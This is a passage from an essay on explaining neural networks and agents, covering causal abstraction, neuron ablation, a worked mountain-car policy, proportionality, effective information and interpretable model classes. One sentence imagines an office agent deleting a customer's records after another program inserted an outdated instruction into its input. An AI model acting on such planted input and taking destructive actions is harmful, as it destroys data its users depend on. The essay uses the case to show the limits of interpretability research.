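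Sutter and colleagues' experiments suggest that this is a practical problem too. In their task, a text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with a phrase like "Kristi gave it to", so the correct answer is Juana. Their candidate algorithm checks the order of the names and chooses the person who isn't giving. They tried to find this algorithm in Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. With a complicated map, interchange accuracy reached 100% even in untrained models with random weights. They could also fit the algorithm, though less well, to the two smallest trained models, which couldn't do the task.

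With a linear map, the largest model's score rose roughly in step with its ability to do the task. This fits Sutter and colleagues' intuition that linear maps find what is really there, but they say they can't justify it formally. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself.

In another, more useful test, they applied a complicated map to names it hadn't been trained on, and its accuracy was low. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Researchers should therefore fit the map on one set of examples and score it on examples that are substantially different.

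### Removing neurons from a large model

Researchers can't test every circuit in a large language model, so they usually choose a group of neurons and see what happens when they remove it. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, describes a demonstration by the company Goodfire on Qwen3-32B, a model with about 32 billion weights. The model answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King* that takes two steps, from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons connected with the film, the model answered "Simba" and gave "Scar" a probability of 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left this probability at 0.91.

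The experiment intervenes at Marr's implementation level but helps explain part of the algorithmic level. It is evidence that the answer depends on these neurons, and it is consistent with the idea that the model reaches Simba as an intermediate step before Scar. It doesn't show the rest of the algorithm or why training produced it.

Even the step through Simba should be treated with caution. In Yavuz's tests, small models typically got two-step questions wrong by stopping at the middle step, for example by answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. Removing important neurons might just make the large model fail in the same way. Removing random neurons didn't have this effect, so not just any damage causes it, but that doesn't show that the 18 neurons hold information about the film.

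Yavuz ran similar experiments on groups of 12 neurons, though not Goodfire's, in three models with between 1 and 2 billion weights. He asked each model two-step questions and replaced the activity of the 12 neurons with their activity when the model was asked the first step's question, such as who the main character of *The Lion King* is. The model then favored the answer to the first step in 28 of 32 cases. Changing 12 random neurons in the same way never had this effect.

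A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. Most groups were larger than necessary. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, the group contained two subsets with no neurons in common, each able to change the preferred answer on its own. This happened more often when the model had been less confident in its original answer. Groups also worked on reworded versions of the same question but had much weaker effects on other questions.

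Disabling neurons can show that a model depends on them without showing what information they carry. In a simpler experiment, Yavuz asked a small model to choose which of two cities was a country's capital. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right city by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero did almost nothing. But when he gave the 12 neurons the values they had during *other* capital questions, the preference hardly changed. Their activity was nearly the same whichever country he asked about. The model depended on the neurons being active, but Yavuz found no sign that they carried information about any particular capital.

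One researcher ran these small experiments, with about ten questions for each model, but they are enough to show that comparing a group of neurons with random neurons can't establish what the group represents.

### Choosing among explanations that pass

One response is to accept several explanations, as long as each lets us predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable, and Williams and colleagues argue that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules without asking which is the real level. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect more than one explanation. Any circuit is a perfect but useless interpretation of itself, so a useful interpretation must leave out some detail, and the interpretation we get depends on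 how much we choose to leave out.

But two explanations at the same level of detail can still differ in ways that matter. Suppose the developers of the lamp-seeking agent find and delete a circuit that steers it towards lamps. If another circuit can do the same job, the agent may keep seeking lamps. Yavuz mentions earlier studies in which researchers disabled the parts of a language model that normally performed a task, and other parts took over. Knowing about either circuit might be enough to predict the agent's next turn, but the developers need to know about both to remove the behaviour.

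Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute that raises a similar problem. Makelov and colleagues objected that interventions can activate normally dormant pathways, and so give a false picture of how the network works. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that their explanations still allowed prediction and control. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute goes away once each side says what its explanation is for, but I expect a developer to care about both purposes.

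Another response is to restrict which explanations are allowed, for example by accepting only linear maps or choosing the circuit with the fewest parts. These rules reduce the number of candidates, but each needs a justification. Sutter and colleagues point to evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear map could miss. They recommend linear maps only when there is reason to think the information is stored linearly. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that researchers should reject an explanation for having one more neuron than its rival. They prefer to require that an explanation also account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

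Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point about sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a long list. Anyone who uses the tool has already assumed that features combine linearly and that only a few are active at once, though it may seem free of assumptions.

I think the best response is to demand several kinds of evidence, which Méloux and colleagues attribute to a proposal by Vilas and colleagues. Different tests catch different mistakes. An interchange can show that a network doesn't use a neuron in the way its activity suggests. Testing on new examples can show that a map has memorised its training data, and using values from other questions can identify neurons that only need to be active. Building the circuit by hand tests whether the explanation is complete enough to work. Several explanations may still pass all of these tests,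 but one that does is much less likely to be an artefact of a single method.

### Whether there is an explanation to find

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that researchers are looking for something that really exists. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The world contains regularities, and so do training data taken from it.
2. A network that does well on new examples must have learned some of these regularities.
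3. What it has learned therefore has structure, which someone could describe more briefly than by listing every input and output.
4. The network uses this structure to compute its answers, so an explanation of its behaviour is already implicit inside it.

They call this implicit explanation the ur-explanation and use it to distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's. For example, someone who thinks a rot-13 program looks up words, when it actually shifts letters, may predict its outputs correctly but is wrong about its steps.

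They also hold that a network has only one ur-explanation. This is compatible with Méloux and colleagues' results, because there could be one true account of how a network works even if the available tests can't identify it. But it doesn't help much in choosing between accounts. A complete copy of the network would match every intermediate step, but nobody would understand it. People need something shorter, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi, like Räz, think the best choice depends on the reader and their purpose.

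The weakest step in the argument is the inference from a network's success to structure that people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb. A network might also use concepts that no human could grasp. They call the hope that networks don't use such concepts the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and say that it is a conjecture for which they offer no arguments.

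Even so, they give the developers of the lamp-seeking agent something practical to do. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, they say that a pattern of activity represents something if it meets three conditions. For the lamp, these would be:

- **Information.** The pattern changes with the position of the lamp, so that the developers can read the position from it.
- **Use.** If they remove this information, the agent gets worse at heading for the lamp.
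- **Misrepresentation.** If the lamp is on the right and they insert the pattern from a run in which it was on the left, the agent turns left.

If a pattern passes, the developers will know that the agent represents the lamp and uses this representation to steer, but not whether it wants the lamp or mistakes it for a sign of an exit. To find out, they could look for a separate pattern that represents exits and test whether the lamp affects the agent's route only by changing that pattern.

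### Parts and wholes

Kästner and Crook defend mechanistic explanation for a different reason. They criticize what they call the divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers develop separate methods for separate questions. One such method, LIME, fits a simple model around a single decision to show which parts of the input mattered most. Others identify what a rejected loan applicant would have to change to be accepted. Kästner and Crook agree that these methods are useful, but argue that no collection of their results will explain how the whole system works or show what it will do in a new situation.

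One example is CLIP, a network that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A method like LIME could show that the label mattered, but not why. When researchers examined the network, they found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This explained the mistake and let them predict similar ones. A system that scans airport luggage for weapons might have the same weakness, and testing could not find every such weakness because there are too many possible images.

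This is a good argument for looking inside an agent, but there is little evidence that doing so can explain a whole system. Olah and colleagues' curve circuit is one part of the early layers of one image classifier. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that research so far covers only toy models or small fragments of larger ones, and that the field has no accepted measures of how faithful or complete an explanation is. Someone who understands one fragment very well could still be surprised by the rest of the network.

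Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that mechanistic interpretability explains only the model, which is often just one part of the deployed system. Suppose an office agent deletes a customer's records because another program put an outdated instruction into the model's input. Even if the developers could trace, neuron by neuron, how the model got from that input to the delete command, they would still have to look outside the model to find out why the instruction was there.

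## Comparing explanations at different levels

A team that has studied an agent in all these ways may have four explanations of the same behaviour and still have to decide which to rely on. This decision is easier to understand for a very small agent, because anyone with a calculator can check every claim about it.

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) prints such an agent as part of an experiment on how readable different kinds of policy are. The agent drives a car in a simulated valley and must reach a flag on the right-hand hill. The engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so the car needs a run-up.

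### A policy of nine numbers

The Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* gives the rules of this standard test. Positions run from −1.2 on the left to 0.6 on the right, and the flag is at 0.5. The car starts at rest between −0.6 and −0.4, near the bottom of the valley. At each step the agent receives only the car's position x and its velocity v, which is negative when the car moves left. The agent can push the car left, push it right or do nothing. A push changes the velocity by 0.001, while gravity can change it by up to 0.0025. The agent loses a point for every step, and the attempt ends after 200 steps.

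The policy calculates a score for each action and takes the action with the highest score:

- Push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
- Do nothing: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63
- Push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

When the car is at rest at −0.5, the scores are 0.09 for left, −0.53 for nothing and 0.44 for right, so the policy pushes right. Working through the formulas from there gives this run:

| Steps | Push | What the car does |
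|---|---|---|
| 1–37 | Right | Climbs a little way, to −0.27 |
| 38–64 | Left | Rolls back through the valley and up the left slope to −0.93 |
| 65–109 | Right | Slows down, turns at −1.02 and crosses the valley to 0.36 |
| 110–112 | None | Coasts to 0.46 |
| 113–114 | Left | Slows slightly but still passes the flag |

We can explain this run in at least four ways. We can say that training rewarded quick arrivals, at least indirectly, since Kohler and colleagues fit policies like this one to the actions of neural networks that had learned from the reward. We can also say that the agent wants to reach the flag, that it follows the rule "push the way you are moving", or that it compares three scores, which depend on nine numbers.

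### Accuracy and brevity

Accuracy comes first because an explanation that predicts the wrong actions does not describe the agent being explained. The rule "push the way you are moving" does fairly well, predicting 99 of the 113 decisions (88%) that the policy made while the car was moving.

The rule's mistakes follow a pattern. Eight of the 14 came on the left slope, where the policy began pushing right while the car was still rolling left. The rule also omits two speed limits that the policy follows at position −0.5. There, the policy pushes left only if the car is moving left faster than about 0.009, and it stops pushing if the car is moving right faster than about 0.067.

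A percentage also depends on which cases we test. If the car starts at −0.4 instead of −0.5, the policy pushes right on every step. The car creeps up to about −0.37, slides back, and keeps rocking around −0.386, where the push balances gravity, until its 200 steps run out. The rule is wrong whenever the car slides left, which is more than 40% of the steps. A car that followed the rule would start pushing left as soon as it slid back, which would give it enough of a run-up to reach the flag. Someone who tested the rule only on successful runs would not expect the policy to fail here.

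Short explanations are preferable partly because people can remember them and use them in new cases without a computer. A short explanation that fits many observations is also less likely to fit them by luck, because it has fewer parts that somebody could have adjusted. A list of all 114 pushes accurately describes this run but doesn't help explain the next one.

Brevity is worthless without accuracy, though, and "the car moves about" is shorter than any of our explanations. It is better to ask how much accuracy each extra detail buys. For positions left of about 0.41, we can replace the simple rule with this one:

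- Push left if v is below 0.0443x + 0.0133.
- Do nothing if v is above 0.0476 − 0.0389x.
- Otherwise push right.

This is longer, but it reproduces the policy almost exactly, including its failure at −0.4. To the right of 0.41, the policy only pushes left or does nothing, whatever the speed, which is surprising if its goal is to reach a flag at 0.5.

### Including what makes the difference

The philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed that a cause should be proportional to its effect, including what makes the difference and no more. In his example, a pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck at red targets and nothing else. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. "It was red" explains the peck better than "it was scarlet", because she would also have pecked at a crimson target.

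According to *Proportionality* (2021), Yablo thinks the claim about scarlet is false. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, reads him differently and treats the claim as true but less informative. For Woodward, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, and changing the target from scarlet to blue would stop Sophie pecking. A causal explanation can fail by describing a dependence that doesn't exist or by leaving out one that does. The claim about scarlet fails in the second way, because it leaves out what happens with the other shades of red.

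Similarly, suppose the car is at −0.5 with a velocity of −0.03, and the policy pushes left because the velocity is below about −0.009. "Its velocity was −0.03" is too specific, since any velocity below that boundary would have had the same result. "It was moving left" is too general, since at a velocity of −0.005 the policy would have pushed right.

The same test applies to the nine numbers. If we add 1 to the last number in each formula, all three scores rise by 1 and the policy acts the same. Only the differences between scores affect how the car drives, so the exact values of the nine numbers include irrelevant details.

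This idea is hard to turn into a precise rule. Woodward's earlier version required each alternative state of the cause to go with a different state of the effect. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, Franklin-Hall (2016) replied with an artificial variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan. Sophie pecks at one and not the other, so the variable meets Woodward's requirement, but it doesn't cover crimson or green. We could do the same to the car by considering only the velocities −0.03 and 0.03. They correctly separate a push left from a push right, but they don't show where the policy switches.

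Shapiro and Sober raised another objection to the rule. They imagined a quantity Y that equals 6 when X is 3 and also when X is 22. It would be absurd to deny that setting X to 3 can cause Y to be 6, even though Y can be 6 without it.

Woodward's revised version handles both cases. We first fix the effect we want to explain, and then, other things being equal, we prefer the explanation that more fully shows what this effect depends on. The variable with only the values scarlet and cyan leaves out some of that dependence, while a formula that gives Y for every X captures all of it, even if two values of X give the same Y.

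Franklin-Hall also argues that proportionality can favor explanations at too *high* a level. Suppose Sophie also pecks when someone tickles her chin or stimulates her brain. We could then explain her peck by saying that either the target was red, or someone tickled her chin, or someone stimulated her brain. This explanation covers more of the ways to make her peck, but gives too little information about what happened. Woodward answers that we should distinguish three separate variables from a single variable that is true if any of the three things occurs.

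This distinction matters for the car too. "It pushed left because the score for left was highest" is true of every push to the left, so on its own it explains almost nothing. If we keep position and velocity as separate variables and give the boundary between them, we can work out which score will be highest and how to change the outcome.

Proportionality doesn't always favor the higher-level explanation. Someone could list every shade in the spectrum and mark the ones that make Sophie peck. Woodward accepts that this list shows what her pecking depends on as well as "red" does. Both descriptions satisfy proportionality, so the reason to use "red" is that it is shorter.

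### What survives a change

Stability is the degree to which a causal relationship continues to hold when background conditions change. It matters because people usually want an explanation to help them deal with a new situation, and a relationship that holds only under test conditions won't do that.

Suppose we move the flag to −1.1, on the left hill, without retraining the agent. If the agent wants to reach the flag, it should now keep pushing left, which would get it there. But from −0.5 it will make the same journey as before, turning round at −1.02, just short of the flag, and driving right. The policy receives only position and velocity, so moving the flag can't affect what it does in any situation.

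The goal explanation is still useful. It explains why the car spends 27 steps pushing away from a flag on the right, which is that its engine is too weak to reach the flag without a run-up. The rule "push the way you are moving" only restates that the car pushes away. But it is a mistake to assume from the goal explanation that the agent keeps track of the flag.

The nine numbers still describe the trained agent if the developers move the flag after training. If they move the flag before training a new agent, they will probably get different numbers, but knowing that training favours policies that reach the flag quickly will still help them predict where the car goes.

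| Change | Training favours reaching the flag | Push the way you are moving | The nine numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at −0.4 | Wrongly suggests success | Wrongly predicts success | Predict the failure |
| Move the flag, keep the agent | Misleading | No better or worse than before | Still correct |
| Move the flag, train a new agent | Probably still useful | May still be roughly right | Out of date |

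Which explanation is more stable therefore depends on the changes we expect. An operator running this agent in new places should care most about the middle row, while someone deciding how to train the next agent needs the last row. Blanchard (2018) argues that philosophers use "stability" for two different virtues. Whether or not they do, it helps to separate how many changes an explanation holds under from whether it specifies which ones. The two boundaries do well on both counts, because they show exactly which changes in position or velocity will alter the push.

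### Measuring the best level

It would be convenient if a formula could choose the level for us. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, proposes one based on **effective information**, which measures how much difference it makes to a system's next state if we set its present state. It works like this:

1. We set the system to each of its n states equally often and record the probabilities of the next states.
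2. We average these probabilities over all n starting states.
3. For each starting state, we measure in bits how far its own probabilities differ from the average. Effective information is the mean of these n results.

As a formula:

EI = (1/n) × Σ D(next state after setting state i ‖ average next state)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, we take, for each possible next state, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of its probability given the starting state we set to its average probability. We then average these logarithms, weighting each by the next state's probability given that starting state.

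Consider a system with four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves to state 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/3 each. From state 4, it stays there. If we set the system to each of the four states equally often, each state is also the next state a quarter of the time.

Setting the system to 1, 2 or 3 raises the probability of each of these three states from 1/4 to 1/3. This is a factor of 4/3, and log₂(4/3) is 0.415 bits. Setting it to 4 raises the probability of 4 from 1/4 to 1, which gives log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The effective information is:

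(0.415 + 0.415 + 0.415 + 2) / 4 = 0.81 bits

If we now merge states 1, 2 and 3 into a single state, A, the system always stays in whichever state it starts in, A or 4. We start it in each state half the time, so knowing the starting state raises the probability of the state that follows from 1/2 to 1. The effective information rises to 1 bit.

Hoel calls such an increase causal emergence. The detailed description distinguishes between states 1, 2 and 3, but which of them the system is in makes no difference to what happens next. The increase can be much larger. If 999 states lead at random to one another and one state leads only to itself, the detailed description has about 0.01 bits of effective information, while the merged one still has 1 bit.

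The computer scientist Aaronson disputes Hoel's account in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*. According to Hoel, the objection is that the comparison is unfair because it uses different interventions at the two levels. In our example, the detailed calculation sets state 4 a quarter of the time, but the merged one sets it half the time. If the detailed calculation also sets 4 half the time, and sets 1, 2 and 3 a sixth of the time each, every setting makes the states that can follow it twice as likely as they are on average. The result is then exactly 1 bit, the same as for the merged calculation, so merging has no advantage.

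Hoel replies in *a primer on causal emergence* that the states we try equally often should be those of the level we are studying. Someone testing a light switch tries "up" and "down" equally often and shouldn't have to count how many arrangements of atoms correspond to each. This is a reasonable description of how people run experiments. But the extra 0.19 bits then come from a decision about how to test the system, so by themselves they aren't enough to show that the higher level has causal powers the lower one lacks.

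Another problem is that the measure can favor merging states that have different effects. In Hoel's example with eight states, merging seven of them gives the highest score, even though those seven lead to different next states with different probabilities. The merged state's effect is an average that may not match the effect of any of the seven. Doctors had a similar problem with total cholesterol. It combines two kinds that affect heart disease differently, so knowing the total is much less useful than knowing the amount of each.

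The measure is also difficult to apply. The review *Emergence* (2025) points out that someone has to either choose how to group the states beforehand or search for the grouping with the highest score. The number of possible groupings rises from 15 for four states to 115,975 for ten. The mountain car's position and velocity vary continuously, so somebody would first have to decide how to divide them into a finite number of states.

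In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) accepts some of the criticism. He notes that other researchers have objected to giving all interventions equal weight, and that his first theory picked out a single best level even though many systems seem to work at several. The new theory follows a path from the most detailed description to a coarser one and measures what each step adds. Its score is higher when causes make their effects more certain and effects leave less doubt about their causes.

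For our four states, one version of this score starts at 0.41, rises to 0.58 when we merge states 1 and 2, and reaches 1 when we add state 3 to the merged group. Scoring each level is more informative than identifying only the best one. But the new theory still gives equal weight to all the states at each level and doesn't account for what we want to explain. If someone needs to know whether the system is in state 1 or state 3 right now, the description that merges those states doesn't distinguish them, even though its score is 1.

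### Whether the lowest level always wins

Some philosophers would reject the comparison because they think the more detailed explanation is always better. John Bickle's argument starts from what neuroscientists do. They change a molecule in an animal's brain, such as a receptor involved in memory, and see whether the animal behaves differently. If it does, and they can trace how, Bickle thinks the molecular explanation is the one that counts, and that talk of memories and maps is mainly useful for finding it.

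Jaegwon Kim's argument is more abstract:

1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Higher-level states, such as beliefs, depend on physical states but are not identical to them.
3. An event doesn't normally have two separate causes, each sufficient by itself.
4. So the higher-level state has no causal work left to do.

In the car's case, voltages in a computer chip are enough to produce every push. If the boundary between pushing left and pushing right is something more than those voltages, it seems to play no part in causing the pushes.

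The best-known reply is an example from Hilary Putnam. A square peg with sides slightly under an inch passes through a square hole one inch across but not through a round hole of the same width. The peg and the board are rigid, and the peg's diagonal is wider than the round hole. This explains the result much better than calculating the movements of all their atoms would, and it applies whether the peg is wood or steel.

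List's test for mental causes leads to a similar reply to Kim. He and Peter Menzies require a cause to be proportional to its effect. Being on one side of the boundary then counts as a cause of the push, but the exact pattern of voltages does not. On this view, the higher-level cause can exclude the lower-level one, which reverses Kim's conclusion.

List and Menzies' reply depends on their strict definition of a cause. Woodward's looser definition allows both the exact voltages and the boundary to be causes, with the boundary giving the better explanation. This is enough to choose between explanations, and it avoids claiming that the voltages do nothing.

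Woodward uses **conditional irrelevance** to explain what makes a higher level useful. Without the voltages there would be no push, but once we know that the position and velocity are on the left-pushing side of the boundary, learning the exact voltages doesn't change our prediction. *Autonomy generalised* develops this into an account in which higher levels can be partly independent, so that only some lower-level details matter. For example, the atomic structure of Putnam's peg is irrelevant while the peg stays rigid, but we would need to know more about the material if someone heated it.

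Woodward reports an objection from Franklin-Hall and Weslake that a lower-level explanation, in this case one from fundamental physics, answers more questions, at least in principle. He replies that an explanation has to show the dependence it claims. For example, physicists could presumably derive superconductivity in principle from the theory that governs the electrons involved. But Richard Feynman, who had helped to create that theory, said in the mid-1950s that he didn't understand superconductivity. Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer later won a Nobel Prize for explaining it.

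This reply is strong when the lower-level account has billions of parts and nobody has worked out what follows from it, but it is weaker for the car, because anyone can derive the whole run from the nine numbers.

Bickle is also right that people often need the lower level to change something. Suppose an engineer wants to free the car when it gets stuck near −0.386. She can work out what to alter from the formulas, but not from knowing that training favoured reaching the flag. Raising the 0.575 in the score for pushing left to 0.7 makes the policy push left when the car starts to slide back, and the car leaves that position. She would have to test other starts as well, because this change moves the boundary everywhere. But the success of this change shows only that the number matters, and she needed the higher-level description of the problem to know which number to look for.

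### Whether there are separate levels at all

Reductionists and their opponents both assume that explanations belong to distinct levels. Rupert, in *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level*, denies that explanations of the human mind do. Many philosophers distinguish a personal level, which includes conscious thoughts and other states of whole people, from a subpersonal level, which includes processes that people can't observe in themselves. Marr's account of the retina is a standard example of a subpersonal explanation.

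Rupert argues that the best scientific models ignore the boundary between levels. A model of intelligent behaviour may combine a person's memories with unconscious processes if both help to produce the behaviour. Sorting these causes into levels adds nothing to the model. He doesn't deny that beliefs or conscious states exist, or that they differ from other causes. He points out that gases and solids also behave differently without belonging to separate levels of nature.

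Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, finds Marr's scheme useful for language models but calls it a leaky abstraction, because people have to choose where one level ends and the next begins and then defend that choice. Ku and colleagues, for example, put artificial neurons at the implementation level. Someone else could put computer chips there and treat the neurons as part of the algorithm, and no experiment on the model would decide between the two choices.

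These criticisms are reasons not to judge an explanation by its level. It is a bad argument to say that an explanation must be deeper because it is mechanistic, or that facts about circuits can't refute it because it is about goals. The criticisms are much weaker objections to comparing explanations, since we can test whether an explanation is accurate or stable without deciding which level it belongs to. Woodward, too, says he uses the word "level" only for convenience, and that it should mean no more than a local claim about which details become irrelevant once we know others.

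Sometimes the best explanation is a mixture. At −0.386, the policy starts pushing left only if the car is sliding back faster than about 0.004. A car that starts from rest at −0.4 never moves faster than about 0.0011, because a push to the right almost exactly balances gravity there. Explaining why the car gets stuck requires both facts, the first about the algorithm and the second about the valley.

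### An order of tests

The criteria can conflict, so the order in which we apply them matters. The following order works for the car and should also work for larger agents.

1. **Fix the question and what the answer is for.** An operator might ask why the car fails to reach the flag from −0.4 when it succeeds from −0.5, in order to decide where the agent is safe to use.
2. **Write down what each explanation predicts before running the test.** Both "it wants to reach the flag" and "push the way you are moving" suggest that the car should succeed from −0.4. An explanation that makes no prediction about the operator's question can't answer it, though it may answer another.
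3. **Check accuracy on ordinary cases, and then on the kind of case in the question.** The short rule gets 88% of decisions right on the successful run, but it is wrong about the failure. The two boundaries and the nine numbers are right about both.
4. **Make a change on which the explanations disagree.** Moving the flag separates a policy that tracks it from one that doesn't. With a larger agent, it makes sense to begin with changes that are likely to happen in use, since nobody can try them all.
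5. **Remove details that make no difference, and look for ones that are missing.** Adding the same amount to all three scores leaves every push unchanged, so the operator can drop the exact scores and keep the boundaries. She also has to add the balance between the engine and gravity, without which the boundaries don't explain why the car stays where it is.
6. **Choose the shortest of the explanations that are left.** For the operator, this is the mixed explanation, in which the car never slides back fast enough to make the policy push left. The engineer who has to repair the policy still needs the formulas.

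If several explanations pass, as many circuits did in the networks that computed XOR, it is safest to act only on what they agree about until someone finds a change that distinguishes them. If none passes, we need more detail, perhaps from more than one level. Effective information may help us choose which states to merge when we know the probability of every transition between states, but the merged description still has to pass the same tests.

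Brevity is the last criterion because people are so likely to start with it. "It wants to reach the flag" is short and fits every successful run, but an operator relying on it wouldn't expect the car to fail to reach the flag within 200 steps when started at −0.4.

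## Judging whether a class of agents is interpretable

The mountain-car policy is linear, and people often call linear policies interpretable. If every linear policy were interpretable, a regulator could approve one without studying it. A sceptic might reply that no fixed class of interpretable agents exists. This claim has no clear author, but KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015) came close to one version of it by doubting that deep learning is less interpretable than linear models when a data set is large and its inputs are highly correlated.

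The claim can mean at least four things:

- **Form guarantees nothing.** Knowing that a policy is a decision tree or a linear rule isn't enough to know that people can understand it.
- **No class is best everywhere.** Whichever class we choose, another will combine readability and performance better on some task.
- **Interpretability depends on the reader.** A class is interpretable only to certain people for certain purposes.
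- **Capable agents can't be interpretable.** An agent that is good enough at difficult tasks is too complex for people to understand, whatever class its policy belongs to.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. For example, a person who thinks that form guarantees nothing may still find small trees easy to understand. All four claims are about classes of policy. Whether agents themselves form a definite class is a separate question, and McGregor and colleagues' theorem gives us reason to doubt that they do.

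### What a policy's form guarantees

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, starts from a strict standard called simulatability. To understand a model fully, a person should be able to take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. Lipton notes that simulatability could refer either to the amount of calculation behind one prediction or to the size of the whole model.

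Working out one decision can take far less time than reading the whole model. A decision tree is a branching series of tests, such as "Is the applicant's income above $30,000?", and each path ends at a leaf that gives the answer. A full tree of depth 20 has 1,048,575 tests, but each decision uses only 20 of them. At five seconds a test, a person could work out one decision in 100 seconds, while reading all the tests would take about 61 days without a break.

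Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because large ones may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Extending the XOR example shows how large a tree can get. Suppose a policy has 20 inputs, each 0 or 1, and acts only when an odd number of them are 1. A tree can't skip any input, since changing that input would change whether the policy should act, so it needs a separate leaf for each of the 1,048,576 possible combinations of inputs.

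The network that computed XOR with two neurons needs only 20 for this task, and a full description of it fits on half a page. The first neuron adds up the inputs. The second subtracts 1 from that total, the third subtracts 2, and so on up to the twentieth, which subtracts 19. If the result would be negative, the neuron outputs 0. The network's output is the first neuron's activity minus twice the second's, plus twice the third's, and so on with alternating signs.

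The way a policy is written can also make it look harder than it is. A person who knows the rule "act if the number of 1s is odd" can predict the million-leaf tree's output in seconds. If the tree's branches can rejoin, 39 tests are enough, because after each input we need to remember only whether the count so far is odd.

Lipton describes another kind of transparency, in which each input, number and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Linear models seem to do well here, since each weight looks like the strength of a connection between an input and the answer. But he warns that a weight can change from positive to negative when we add other inputs. His example is vaccination and the risk of flu, which these invented figures illustrate:

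| People who caught flu | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 96 of 800 (12%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Younger | 4 of 200 (2%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
| Everyone | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 72 of 1,000 (7.2%) |

A linear model that receives only vaccination status adds 2.8 percentage points to a vaccinated person's predicted risk. A model that also receives age group subtracts 5 points. Both models fit their data correctly, but someone who took the first model's weight as the effect of the vaccine would wrongly conclude that the vaccine raises risk.

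*Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* makes a similar claim about other kinds of model. Its example is a small diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make a pavement wet and therefore slippery. The diagram looks very easy to interpret, partly because a person chose its five variables and gave them familiar names. A system that learned thousands of variables from data wouldn't come with such names. This is a good reason to doubt such diagrams' reputation for being interpretable, but it doesn't show that they are always as hard to interpret as neural networks.

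A model's form does guarantee some things. According to Lipton, we can prove that training a linear model will lead to a single solution, even on unseen data, but we can't prove this for deep networks. This guarantee matters if a company retrains its model automatically every night.

A class can also include a size limit. "Decision trees with at most 16 leaves" is a fixed class, and using any tree in it requires reading at most 15 tests. The claim that form guarantees nothing about simulatability therefore fails for classes with strict size limits, though it holds for classes with none. People may disagree about where to put the limit, but Lipton thinks human abilities keep this disagreement within several orders of magnitude. That would rule out a limit of a million tests but still allow disagreement between 16 and 1,600.

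### Comparing classes task by task

Even if every class contains some unreadable policies, one class might still be the best choice for every task. Kohler and colleagues tested this on 16 tasks, consisting of eight control problems such as the mountain car, four simulated robots and four Atari games. They took neural networks that had already learned the tasks and trained simpler policies to copy them. The copies belonged to four classes:

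- **Linear policies** calculate weighted sums of the inputs.
- **Decision trees** compare one input at a time with a fixed number.
- **Oblique trees** can combine inputs in a single test, such as "Is v below 0.0443x + 0.0133?"
- **Small neural networks** have up to two layers of 16 neurons.

On the control problems and robots, the best way to make a copy was to let it act and record what the original network would have done in each situation. Copying only the original's own runs worked less well, probably because an imperfect copy soon reaches situations the original never visits. Kohler and colleagues produced about 40,000 policies, with different sizes and repeated runs.

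They couldn't ask people to read so many policies, so they used two stand-ins for human effort. The time a computer takes to choose an action represents the effort of working out one action, and the program's size in bytes represents the effort of reading the whole program. To make the comparison fair, they first rewrote every policy as a plain sequence of Python instructions. Without this step, policies of the same class scored almost the same whatever their size.

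By running time, trees came out as more interpretable than networks. By program size, a network could beat a tree with a similar number of parameters. The best trade-off between these scores and performance also changed with the task:

| Task | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, landing a spacecraft | 8 | A network had the best trade-off |
| HalfCheetah, a running robot | 17 | Some fairly readable policies solved the task |
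| Pong | 20 | A tree had the best trade-off, and the least readable policies failed |
| Seaquest, a submarine game | 180 | None of the copies solved the task |

LunarLander and Pong are enough to refute the claim that one class always has the best trade-off, provided that we accept the measures.

The best class might change from one task to another. The mountain-car policy stops pushing left at a critical velocity that depends on the position, and this boundary is a slanted line. An oblique tree can represent the line with one test, but an ordinary tree can only approximate it with a staircase, and each extra stair takes more tests. In a task where each input matters separately, the ordinary tree would do just as well without any multiplication.

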